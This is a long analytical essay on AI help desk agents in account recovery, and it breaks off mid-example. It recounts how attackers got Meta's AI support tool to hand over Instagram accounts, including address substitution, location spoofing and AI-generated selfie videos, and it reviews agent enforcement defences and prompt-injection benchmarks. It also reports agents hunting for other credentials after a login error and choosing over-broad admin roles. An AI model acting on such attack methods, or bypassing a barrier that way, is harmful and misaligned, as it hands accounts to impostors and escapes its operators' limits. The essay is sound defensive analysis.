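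Consistency helps the defender when software enforces the check. Clorox's procedure was apparently a set of instructions that a clerk could ignore. An agent with the same instructions and an unrestricted reset tool could ignore them too, and Meta's recovery tool showed that an agent can give accounts to the wrong people. An employer could give both its agents and its human help desk a reset tool that cannot run until another program has confirmed the recovery codes or the passkey, so that neither could skip that step.

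Agents don't get tired, which should make them less likely to skip steps. But Clorox blames its losses on disregard for procedure, and the published excerpts don't show whether tiredness played a part. Temoshok and colleagues list collusion between a support worker and an attacker as a threat to login systems. An attacker can't bribe an agent, but he would have reason to bribe the employees who can change its instructions or approve its exceptions.

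An agent's actions are also easy to log in detail, but a log can help stop an attack only if a person or program checks it while the attack is happening. Clorox's recordings provided evidence for a lawsuit two years later but didn't prevent the second round of resets on the same day. A program could check an agent's resets for several requests from one device, or for a reset on an ordinary account followed within hours by one on an administrator's account.

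It's less clear who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. A clerk who makes a mistake can be fired, and the contractor can be sued, as Cognizant was by Clorox for $380 million. The two companies still disagree about what Cognizant was responsible for, despite a ten-year relationship and recordings of the calls. An employer that buys an agent could have the same dispute with its vendor, so the contract should specify who sets the identity checks, who tests them and who pays when an impostor passes.

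The evidence favors using an agent for people who can present something software can verify, such as a saved code and a working passkey. If someone has lost all such proof, the agent can explain what to bring and book an appointment, but a human employee should call them back or meet them before anyone issues a new credential.

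## The AI recovery tool that gave away Instagram accounts

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool for access. The tool, which belonged to Instagram's owner, Meta, sent them password reset links without proof that they owned the accounts. Meta's letters to state officials explain part of what went wrong. Journalists and security researchers have added more details, although some of their reports contradict what Meta has said.

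### Why Meta automated account recovery

Maria can walk over to her employer's IT department when she can't log in to payroll, but if she loses her Instagram account, she depends on whatever support Meta offers. *Class Action Complaint* (2024), a lawsuit over hacked accounts, alleges that Meta "decimated" its support team in layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023. It cites a letter in which state attorneys general reported that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year.

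Meta conceded in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its support "hasn't always met expectations", and announced that it was testing an AI support assistant. It also claimed that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. Meta didn't give the underlying rates, and a 30% rise could be from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%. It also didn't explain what it counts as a success. If a company counts every completed recovery, giving an account to an impostor raises its success rate.

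Meta launched the assistant widely on March 19, 2026, and promised that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish", typically responding in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). It could reset passwords and change profile settings, at first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, who need help most but are the hardest to identify. That rollout started with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

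In the same announcement, Meta said people would still make its highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. It assigned password resets to the assistant. Meta therefore wanted a person involved before it restored an account it had disabled, but not before it gave someone a new way to log in to a user's account.

Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* quotes Meta's claim in March that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems". In Meta's post, that sentence comes from a passage about systems that find scams and other banned content, so it is little evidence of how Meta tested account recovery.

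### One request, from username to reset link

Meta described the fault in *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general. Meta called the tool High Touch Support (HTS). People locked out of Instagram could ask this AI-assisted system to email them a password reset link. Meta didn't explain how HTS relates to the assistant it had announced in March, but the attackers' videos show conversations with Meta's AI support assistant.

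Suppose a stranger wants Maria's Instagram account. He gives the tool her username and his own email address. The system should compare his address with the one on her account and reject the request because they differ. According to Meta, the system didn't properly check that the addresses matched and sent the password reset link to his address. He could then choose a new password and log in as Maria, unless she had set up two-factor authentication.

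In one of the videos, described by Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant then sent a one-time code to that address, and the code allowed a password reset. According to Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, the news site TechCrunch checked that the code arrived in the attacker's inbox. The code may have made the process look secure, but it only showed that the attacker could read email sent to the address he had supplied.

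The attackers also routed their connections through the area where the account's owner seemed to live. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) infers that the tool relied on location to decide whom to help. Meta had said in December that its systems were getting better at recognizing familiar devices and locations. Checking for a familiar location is reasonably useful against careless attackers, but many Instagram users share where they live publicly.

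### Six weeks before anyone stopped it

Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later. The abuse may have started earlier. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites the security blog The CyberSec Guru, which traced the first mention of the method on Telegram to late March. That would be within about two weeks of the launch.

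By the last weekend of May, the attackers had posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's old account and the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed their haul could be resold for more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story on Monday, June 1.

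Meta hasn't explained how it discovered the problem. It did so on the same day that, according to Krebs on Security, word of the method began to spread across several Telegram channels. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Meta learned of the attack through this publicity rather than its own monitoring.

The end date is also disputed. Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the abuse. The Decoder reports an emergency fix on the evening of May 29, two days before Meta says it knew about the abuse. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports that attacks continued after Meta said the problem was solved. Some of those could have involved accounts that attackers had entered earlier and were still using. I would trust Meta's letter on the date of the fix, because a company lawyer signed it for a state official.

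### What the figure of 20,225 counts

Meta told Maine in a filing that the breach affected 20,225 people. The count covers users whose password was reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose account a stranger "likely accessed". Meta calls the number an upper bound because account owners may have made some of the resets themselves. But *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the article in this week in security that first reported the filing, gave the number as "at least" 20,225.

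ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) counts all 20,225 affected users as Americans. The state figures make that unlikely. Meta counted 30 users in Maine and 37 in Nebraska. The two states have about 3.4 million people together, so that is roughly 20 users per million residents. At that rate, the whole United States would have had around 6,700. Two small states may not be typical, but affected users would have to be very unevenly distributed across the country for all 20,225 to be American.

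Press reports also disagree on whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. The Decoder wrote that the attackers bypassed it entirely, while Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let them complete it. Meta says the attackers could log in only to accounts whose owners had not enabled it. The hackers who released the video also said that their method failed on protected accounts. This is good evidence, because they were showing off and had no reason to understate what they could do. Engadget corrected its article on June 10 to say that protected accounts had been targeted with password resets but not broken into. The contrary reports may have confused the code sent to the attacker's new address with a second factor.

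Meta's count of 20,225 leaves out owners with two-factor authentication, who could still find that their password no longer worked. The count is therefore an upper bound on the accounts that strangers entered between the dates Meta gives, but more people than that may have had their passwords changed.

Spread evenly over 44 days, 20,225 accounts come to about 460 a day, or 19 an hour, which is easy to overlook among ordinary resets on a service of Instagram's size. A limit on the number of resets would have helped only modestly. Even a limit of 12 an hour, the pace of one busy help desk employee, would have let the tool give away 12,672 accounts in that time, and Instagram could hardly serve its honest users with a limit that low. Counting the reset links sent to addresses that the account had never used would have revealed more. By Meta's description of how HTS should have worked, that count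 should have been zero, so even the first such link was worth investigating.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy used the term in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler ran on a commercial computer shared by many customers. It had permission to write to a system folder because it kept statistics there, and the same folder held the company's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records, even though the customer had no permission to change them.

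The compiler, which contained no AI and needed no persuading, got its permission to write from the company and the file name from the customer. It had no way to track which permission went with which request.

The Instagram breach fits this pattern closely. Meta gave HTS the authority to have passwords reset, and the stranger supplied a username and an address. HTS then used that authority for a request the stranger had no right to make. The clerk at Clorox's help desk was allegedly in the same position, since he could reset passwords and the caller told him which accounts to reset.

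Hardy's remedy was for the customer to supply both a file's name and a token proving his right to use the file. For account recovery, the equivalent is proof that the requester controls something belonging to the account, such as one of the recovery codes NIST describes.

### Was it prompt injection?

Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) cites experts who classify the attack as prompt injection, in which a language model takes in text as data but follows it as an instruction. This can happen because the operator's rules, the user's message and any document the model looks up all reach it as text.

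The Decoder, drawing on The CyberSec Guru, compares the attack with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and input separate. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them inside a language model.

Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, disagreed that it was the problem here. He wrote that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, and that the mistake was connecting a support bot in a way that allowed "one-shot account takeovers" (Willison, 2026). The request that 404 Media published supports him. It asks the assistant in a few polite sentences to link a new email address, with no hidden command and no attempt to replace the operator's rules. The assistant offered this service, and the attacker requested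 it for an account that wasn't his.

The two problems need different checks. Suppose the real Maria asks an agent at work to help her log in, and the agent reads the earlier support tickets on her account. A stranger filed one of those tickets and wrote in it that reset links should go to his address. If the agent follows that instruction, that is a prompt injection. Checking Maria's identity would not help, because she would pass. Comparing the destination address with the one on file would still keep the link from reaching the stranger. On Instagram, either check would have been enough, provided it worked.

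### Would a better model have prevented it?

Meta and its critics draw different lessons from the breach. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". On this reading, the model passed on an address as it was supposed to and ordinary software failed to reject it, so a web form connected to the same software would also have given accounts away.

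The critics object to the authority Meta gave the assistant, but for different reasons. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, is concerned about the model's judgment. He told Krebs on Security that chatbots are eager to help and as open to persuasion as human support staff. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls." His objection, that nothing around the model would stop a bad request, is quite close to what Meta admits.

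These explanations make different predictions about a better model.

| What failed | Effect of a better model | Effect of a working address check |
|---|---|---|
| The software behind the tool, as Meta says | Little or none, because the faulty software receives the same address | Requests with a stranger's address fail, whatever the model does |
| The model's judgment, as Goldin suggests | Fewer impostors succeed, but some still do | The same, although an impostor may persuade the model to do something else |
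| The lack of controls around the model, as Westnedge says | Fewer mistakes reach the tools, but nothing stops those that do | It closes this gap and leaves any others open |

Even a large improvement in judgment would have left a problem. If a model refused 99% of fraudulent requests, and attackers had made one request for each of the 20,225 accounts, they would still have received about 200 of them. They could also try again. With 100 independent attempts at one account, the chance that at least one succeeds is

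1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the model refuses 99.9% of an attacker's requests, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. The model might refuse every version of a request, or it might comply nearly every time with a wording that attackers share on Telegram.

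It is unclear how much a better model could have helped, because Meta hasn't said publicly whether the model could see the email address on the account. If it could, a more careful model might have noticed that the addresses differed and stopped. Otherwise, no model could have compared them. Meta could settle this by describing what information the tool gave the model and who was supposed to check it.

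The public evidence suggests that the request worked because of a missing check rather than skilled persuasion. The published request involved hardly any deception, and Meta's description of the bug explains why it succeeded. But I don't think this clears the tool of blame. Meta advertised a single service that would solve a problem from start to finish, and users couldn't have known that the conversation and the address check were separate pieces of software. Meta also chose to let the system accept an address typed by someone who wasn't logged in. If the system could only have sent links to the address on file, it wouldn't have needed to compare addresses.

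Another report points toward Goldin's explanation. According to The Decoder, the blog The CyberSec Guru described a different method circulating on Telegram, which used Facebook's recovery process and still worked when the blog published its article. Attackers reportedly gave Meta's AI invented evidence that someone had compromised the account. If that is accurate, persuasion played a part in this method, and fixing Instagram's address check would not have stopped it. The report rests on a single blog, and Meta's letter covers only Instagram.

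### What Meta repaired, and what the repair leaves open

Meta disabled HTS, removed the faulty code from service and canceled every reset link that the code had generated. It put all potentially affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised not to bring the tool back until the system verified email addresses against the account's existing information before any reset. It was also reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

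According to the Maine filing, Meta planned to notify affected users electronically on June 19, which was 19 days after the discovery. It didn't offer them identity theft protection, though it acknowledged that intruders could have read private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth. It said it didn't know what the intruders had viewed.

The promised address check would stop the attack Meta described, but it would also turn away some real owners. Someone who has lost the email account she used to join Instagram can't receive a link there. If a thief has taken over an account and changed the address on file to his own, a strict check would accept his address and reject the owner's.

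Instagram therefore needs a way for people with a new email address to recover their accounts. *Cómo recuperar una cuenta de Instagram hackeada* (2026), an Infobae guide from late November, explains the process. If the account contains photos of its owner, the person requesting access records a selfie video, turning their head from side to side. If Meta approves the video, it emails a reset link to a secure address the person supplied. For accounts without such photos, Meta asks for the email address or phone number used to sign up and the type of device, such as an iPhone. An impostor could guess the device and may well know the email address.

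The selfie video check is harder to get past, but perhaps not hard enough. Meta says it prefers videos because people can digitally alter photos and identity documents. According to The Decoder, The CyberSec Guru reported that the attackers passed this check in some cases with AI-generated videos made from the owners' public Instagram photos. Meta hasn't confirmed this. If it is true, an impostor can imitate an owner using the same photos that Meta uses to recognize her.

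When a check fails, warning the owner still offers some protection. Infobae says Instagram's email about a changed address includes an option to undo the change. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, received several reset messages before she lost her account. She told Reuters that restoring it took about 5 to 10 minutes. A warning helps much less when nobody is watching the account, such as the Obama White House's, which hadn't posted since 2017. Other victims told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human at Meta.

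It is unclear whether HTS has returned. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, wrote in autumn 2026 that the function would now expand to more countries, but this may only repeat the plan Meta announced in March. It is also unclear whether anyone has sued Meta or a regulator has opened a case over this breach. Meta notified the attorneys general of Maine and Nebraska and, according to ClaimDepot, Vermont, but these notifications don't show that a state has begun proceedings. Meta's shares fell by more than 5% after the news, and Reuters attributed the fall to the breach and to existing worries about the company's spending on AI.

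### Other agents, and the owner who cannot get in

Other companies' chatbots have also accepted requests they should have refused, usually with less at stake. Reuters recalls that someone tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a Tahoe SUV for $1. That attacker did have to manipulate the chatbot, so a better model might have prevented it. The chatbot also could not hand over a car, and a salesperson could refuse to honor the deal. Instagram's tool could give away an account without an employee's approval.

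An agent can also cause a breach without an outside attacker. Tangermann cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, about an AI agent that Meta used internally. In March 2026, the month Meta launched its support assistant, the agent exposed sensitive user data to unauthorized people. The account is too brief to show whether a permission was missing or the agent misused one it had. An identity check at the help desk would not have helped in either case, because nobody was impersonating anyone.

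Taking all authority away from the agent also causes problems. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* describes how Meta permanently disabled Jasmine Ault's Facebook and Instagram accounts, which held 20 years of photos and contacts. She told CBC News that she could talk only to an AI chatbot, which couldn't fix the problem, and that she failed to reach a person even after paying for faster service. Meta closed her appeal within minutes, although it had said in March that people would keep playing a key part in such appeals. The article gives only her side, and Meta may have had a reason that it didn't share with her. If the chatbot had been able to restore her accounts on request, a stranger with a similar story could have asked for them too, so she needed a person with the authority to look into her case.

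## Technical limits on what an agent can change

An employer could tell its help desk agent, in its written instructions, never to reset an administrator's password. The agent would probably comply nearly every time, but the model reads that rule along with the caller's story and any old tickets the agent has looked up, and any of these can outweigh it. A limit has to hold even when someone has persuaded the model to break the rule, or when the rule is no longer in the text the model reads.

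### Why an instruction is not a limit

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) collects measurements of how written rules fail. Developers often keep a coding agent's rules in a file that the agent loads when it starts. One study cited in the paper found that 84–96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the surrounding software, so nothing would stop an agent that ignored them. Rules can also be lost when a conversation grows too long for the model and the software replaces older parts with a summary. In one set of tests, these summaries kept an average of 17% of the constraints users had set.

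An agent may also bypass a barrier when no one is attacking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a programming task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permission requests, agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. This is useful when the other path is harmless, but a help desk agent that can't unlock an account might reset the account's password instead.

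The check therefore belongs at an enforcement point, a piece of software between the agent and the accounts that examines each request and can refuse it. It receives only the name of a tool and its inputs, so a moving story told to the agent has no effect on it. The conversation must not be able to change the enforcement point's rules, its counts of past actions or its records of who approved what. Checking and logging an action took a median of 22 microseconds in Shah and Kathrotia's test software, so speed is no reason to leave the check out.

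### The agent's identity and the requester's rights

The agent should have its own account. If it uses a technician's account, the logs record its actions as the technician's, and disabling the account in an emergency stops the technician's work too. With a separate account, the employer can grant only the few permissions the job needs and shut the agent off in one step.

A separate account for the agent shows which program acted, but not on whose behalf. Meta's recovery tool was authorized to act, but it acted for strangers. Shah and Kathrotia propose that each log entry identify the program that acted, the responsible person or organization, and the approval behind the action.

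Delegated tokens deal with this problem more directly. A token is signed data that specifies what its holder may do and until when. Suppose Maria's manager asks an agent to give her access to a folder. The agent presents a token that carries the manager's rights, and the identity system refuses the request if he couldn't have granted the access himself. The agent therefore has no authority beyond the manager's for anyone to misuse. If it hands part of the job to another agent, it should pass on no more rights than it holds.

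A locked-out employee such as Maria can't delegate the right to unlock her account to an agent. She can't log in to obtain a token, and she has no permission to unlock accounts anyway. The agent has to use its own authority, so it needs more checks than an agent that works for people who have already logged in. The closest substitute for a user's token is one from the recovery process. A separate program verifies Maria's recovery code and issues a token for one action on one account. The agent's unlock tool doesn't work without that token.

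Delegated rights don't protect against a wrong input. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that controlled a smart home. The owner asked it to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added his own ID to the message, and the agent gave him access instead. The attack worked even though the defense being tested had fixed the sequence of actions in advance and the owner had the right to grant access. A manager who tells an agent to give access to "the new colleague named in the ticket" runs the same risk.

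Single-use tokens can fail to limit an approval to one use, because an agent that retries a task after a crash may obtain a fresh token for an approval it has already used. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which the issuer had to keep a lasting count of each approval's uses to prevent this. Each repeated unlock of an account would give an attacker another set of guesses.

### Narrow tools and excluded accounts

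A tool that can only unlock an account can't change its phone number, even if the model reads text telling it to. A general "update user" tool could do both. Each tool's inputs also need limits. An audit cited by Shah and Kathrotia found that three frameworks for building agents controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the input values by default. Without such a check, an agent with a password reset tool could reset anyone's password.

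Some tools can't be made narrow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. An agent that can run scripts with an administrator's credential effectively has all that administrator's rights. The credential a tool uses should therefore have only the permissions the tool needs, and the agent shouldn't be able to read the credential. A narrow tool is also less effective on systems that combine unlocking with a password change, as Entra sometimes does.

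Excluded accounts, which the agent may never act on, should include those of administrators, people who can change the agent's rules, and the agent itself. A fixed list of names becomes outdated when someone gets a new role, so the enforcement point should look up each account's current permissions. This check can still miss indirect power, such as an ordinary account that owns an application with broad permissions. Allowing the agent to act only on listed accounts is safer, but it then can't help anyone left off the list, including the people most needed during an outage.

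### Caps, delays and ways back

A cap on unlocks per account limits an attacker's guess budget, and a cap on the whole agent limits the damage from one flaw. A cap on refused attempts is also useful. In the earlier example, an attacker facing a model that refused 99% of his requests had a 63% chance of success in 100 attempts. If the system stops him after three, his chance is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops and asks a person after its automatic checker has refused three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A help desk should count refusals per account, because an impostor could reset a per-session count by opening a new conversation.

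Attackers can also use caps to shut people out. A stranger who makes three false recovery requests in Maria's name can lock her out of the agent, just as repeated wrong passwords can lock her account. Reaching a cap should therefore send people to a human help desk, and unverified requests shouldn't count toward the company-wide limit. A cap also doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one account and gets it on the first try.

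With a delay and notice, the system waits, perhaps 24 hours, before carrying out a request, and tells the owner at every address and phone number on file how to cancel it. In the earlier cost comparison, an immediate password reset had an expected loss of $200. If 90% of owners would cancel a false request in time, the expected loss falls to $20. But every honest owner has to wait a day, and that comparison valued a wait of two and a half hours at $100. A delay therefore makes little sense for a locked-out payroll clerk, but it suits changes that nobody needs at once, such as a wider role or a second phone for someone whose first still works. It fails if nobody reads the notices or the attacker controls the addresses.

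Being able to reverse an action makes mistakes cheaper, but only some of the consequences go away.

| Action | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking | Lock the account again and end open sessions | Guesses already made and data already read |
| Resetting a credential | Reset it again, end sessions and remove newly added devices | Messages read or sent by the impostor |
| Replacing a second factor | Remove the new device and register the owner's again | Anything done while the new device worked |
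| Widening permissions | Remove the added permissions | Copied data, and any rights the account passed on to others |

When permissions expire automatically, no one has to remember to revoke them. But undoing a change can be dangerous. If Maria reports a stolen phone and the help desk removes it from her account, an "undo" tool would give the thief access again. An agent could safely be allowed to relock an account, but restoring old credentials should require the same proof as adding new ones.

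### Progent: rules on tools and their inputs

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built an enforcement point that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its inputs. In simplified notation, a help desk policy might be:

```
forbid  unlock_account  when account in administrators
allow   unlock_account  when account == "maria"
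```

Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, the agent by default receives an error message and can try something else. A rule can instead be set to stop the agent or prompt the user for a decision.

Nobody could write rules by hand for every task, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading other emails and posting a summary to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes allowing those tools. One of the other emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to the attacker. If this instruction fools the model, the model may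 also propose allowing the agent to send email.

Progent applies a proposed change automatically only if it gives the agent no new rights. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, the condition is

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether the proposed policy P′ would allow any call that the current policy P would block. If so, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Text in the model's input therefore can't expand the agent's rights without approval. The approver can be a person or a setting that accepts or rejects all expansions. Operators can also add fixed policies that override the generated ones.

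Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in text that the agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the agents remained about as successful at legitimate tasks on both. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, a kind of attack Progent isn't designed to stop.

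The low attack rates mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. They don't test the guarantee that rights can't grow without approval, because the researchers simulated a careless user by accepting every expansion automatically. GPT-4o's first policy alone cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a human reviewed the policies, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a reviewer would at least have time to read them.

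Newer models resist planted instructions better, though unevenly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Such attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. An employer that relied on the model alone would have to check its resistance again whenever it changed models.

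Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the tool calls a task needs or change only what the agent writes. It also doesn't cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, and the version that sits in front of an existing agent can't control that agent's built-in tools. Users can weaken Progent by approving bad expansions or describing a task vaguely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make errors when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. Requiring approval prevents this loosening only if the approver refuses it.

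Progent assumes that the user is honest, which is a more basic problem for a help desk. If an impostor asks the agent to unlock Maria's account, the model will write a policy that allows this. The generated rules can protect the agent from instructions hidden in old tickets, but only the employer's fixed policies and proof of identity can protect it from a dishonest user.

### SEAgent: rules on where information came from

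SEAgent, a system Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, takes into account what led up to a tool call. It uses mandatory access control, in which rules set for the whole system apply whatever an agent decides. SEAgent records each exchange among users, agents, tools and databases as a link in a graph. Every tool has five labels: whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is personal; and whether that output is trusted or "unfiltered". Agents and databases have some of the same labels.

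A policy consists of a goal (allow, deny or ask the user), a path through the graph, and a rule about the labels along it. In simplified form, one of the tested policies is:

```
Goal  deny
Path  tool A -> * -> tool B
Rule  A is external and unfiltered, and B writes or
      executes with moderate or high sensitivity
```

The asterisk stands for any participant. Once an agent has read unfiltered text from outside, this policy blocks it from making sensitive changes, whatever the text contained. SEAgent tries the most specific policies first and applies the first one that matches. Unlike Progent, it allows a call that matches no policy, so a case the policy writer overlooked goes through.

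Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo and InjecAgent to test attacks. They extended InjecAgent, which has 80 tools, with attacks through poisoned databases. For ordinary tasks, they used API-Bank and measured the share of tool calls and inputs that were correct.

| Test | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, successful attacks that cause harmful actions | 7–22% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, successful data theft | 43–46% | 0% |
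| InjecAgent, successful attacks through poisoned databases | 50–80% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 39.1% | 0% |
| API-Bank, correct calls in tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| API-Bank, correct calls in tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| API-Bank, correct calls in tasks with three or more tools | 63.4% | 67.9% |

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two legitimate API-Bank tasks, both after the agent had read Wikipedia. But the zeros and the task success results come from different groups of tests. The policy above would also block a legitimate request to pay a bill that arrived by email, if the email tool counted as external and unfiltered. API-Bank may contain few such tasks.

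Usability also depends on the SEAgent component that carries information from one request to the next. With it switched on, average correctness on API-Bank fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest, but correctness on tasks with two tools fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. In a separate test with several cooperating agents, overall success rose from 72.0% to 74.2% on travel tasks and from 52.5% to 63.1% on mortgage tasks. The researchers ran that test without labels or policies, so it doesn't measure how much the rules reduce success.

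The evidence on confused deputy attacks comes from one worked example. In it, a web search agent from an unverified source tells a smart lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocks the call because the path starts at the unverified agent. Ji and colleagues found no large test set for such attacks.

The policies aren't exhaustive, and the labels can't change while the system runs. A language model proposes the labels and a person corrects them. On the 80 InjecAgent tools, the model's labels agreed closely with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but agreement on sensitivity was lower, at 0.77. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while the annotators rated it moderate because it could lead to phishing.

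An employer would have the same trouble labeling its ticket system. If the system is labeled "local", the policy above won't stop an instruction a stranger planted in a ticket. If it's labeled "external" and "unfiltered", the agent can't unlock anything after reading a ticket. The tested policies cover paths that start from tools, databases and unverified agents, so an impostor in the chat triggers none of them. SEAgent keeps different users' data apart but doesn't verify their identities.

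### Human approval as a limit

Separation of duties means the party asking for a change doesn't also approve it. An agent must not approve its own requests or choose the approver, and the engineer who maintains its rules shouldn't approve exceptions to them. Two-person approval adds a second reviewer, so deceiving or bribing one person isn't enough to get a change approved. Both controls depend on the reviewers looking at what they approve.

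According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission requests they see in Claude Code. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

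Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic checker the default, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. A help desk supervisor who could lose her job might be more careful. But independent research also finds shallow review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness training alone may not help much.

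People also seem to approve requests more readily with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, and hardly changed for two other agents with small samples. Better code could explain some of the rise, but people who reviewed several agents tended to become more lenient toward most of them, which suggests that the reviewers changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the agent would do.

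The odds calculation from the section on identity checks shows how little a habitual click adds. Suppose a supervisor approves 97% of genuine password resets and catches 13.6% of fraudulent ones, borrowing Anthropic's figures for illustration. Her approval multiplies the odds that a request is genuine by

0.97 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 1.12

In the earlier example, a reset needed a check that multiplied the odds by about 30. Two supervisors who decided independently would multiply them by only 1.26 and catch about a quarter of the fraud. The gain would be smaller if the second approved because the first had.

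Approval can work better if requests are rare and easy to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs that ask about every action, once about a whole plan, or only when the agent tries to leave a permitted area. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject some simply because they dislike them.

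The request should also describe the effect of the change. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which an automatic checker blocked. A tired approver might accept a role's technical name but would probably hesitate at "can reset every password in the company". To confirm identity, the approver needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a call to Maria on a number already on file, because the agent's summary may only repeat an impostor's story.

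An automatic checker could act as another reviewer. Anthropic's checker reads the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. At a help desk, the user's messages may come from an impostor, so a checker like this shouldn't be the only approver.

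### A locked-out employee asks for help

Suppose Maria's employer has put these limits on an agent, and her account locks the day before payroll. She opens a chat from the login page.

1. Maria gives her account name. The agent starts a recovery request with a tool that accepts only that name.
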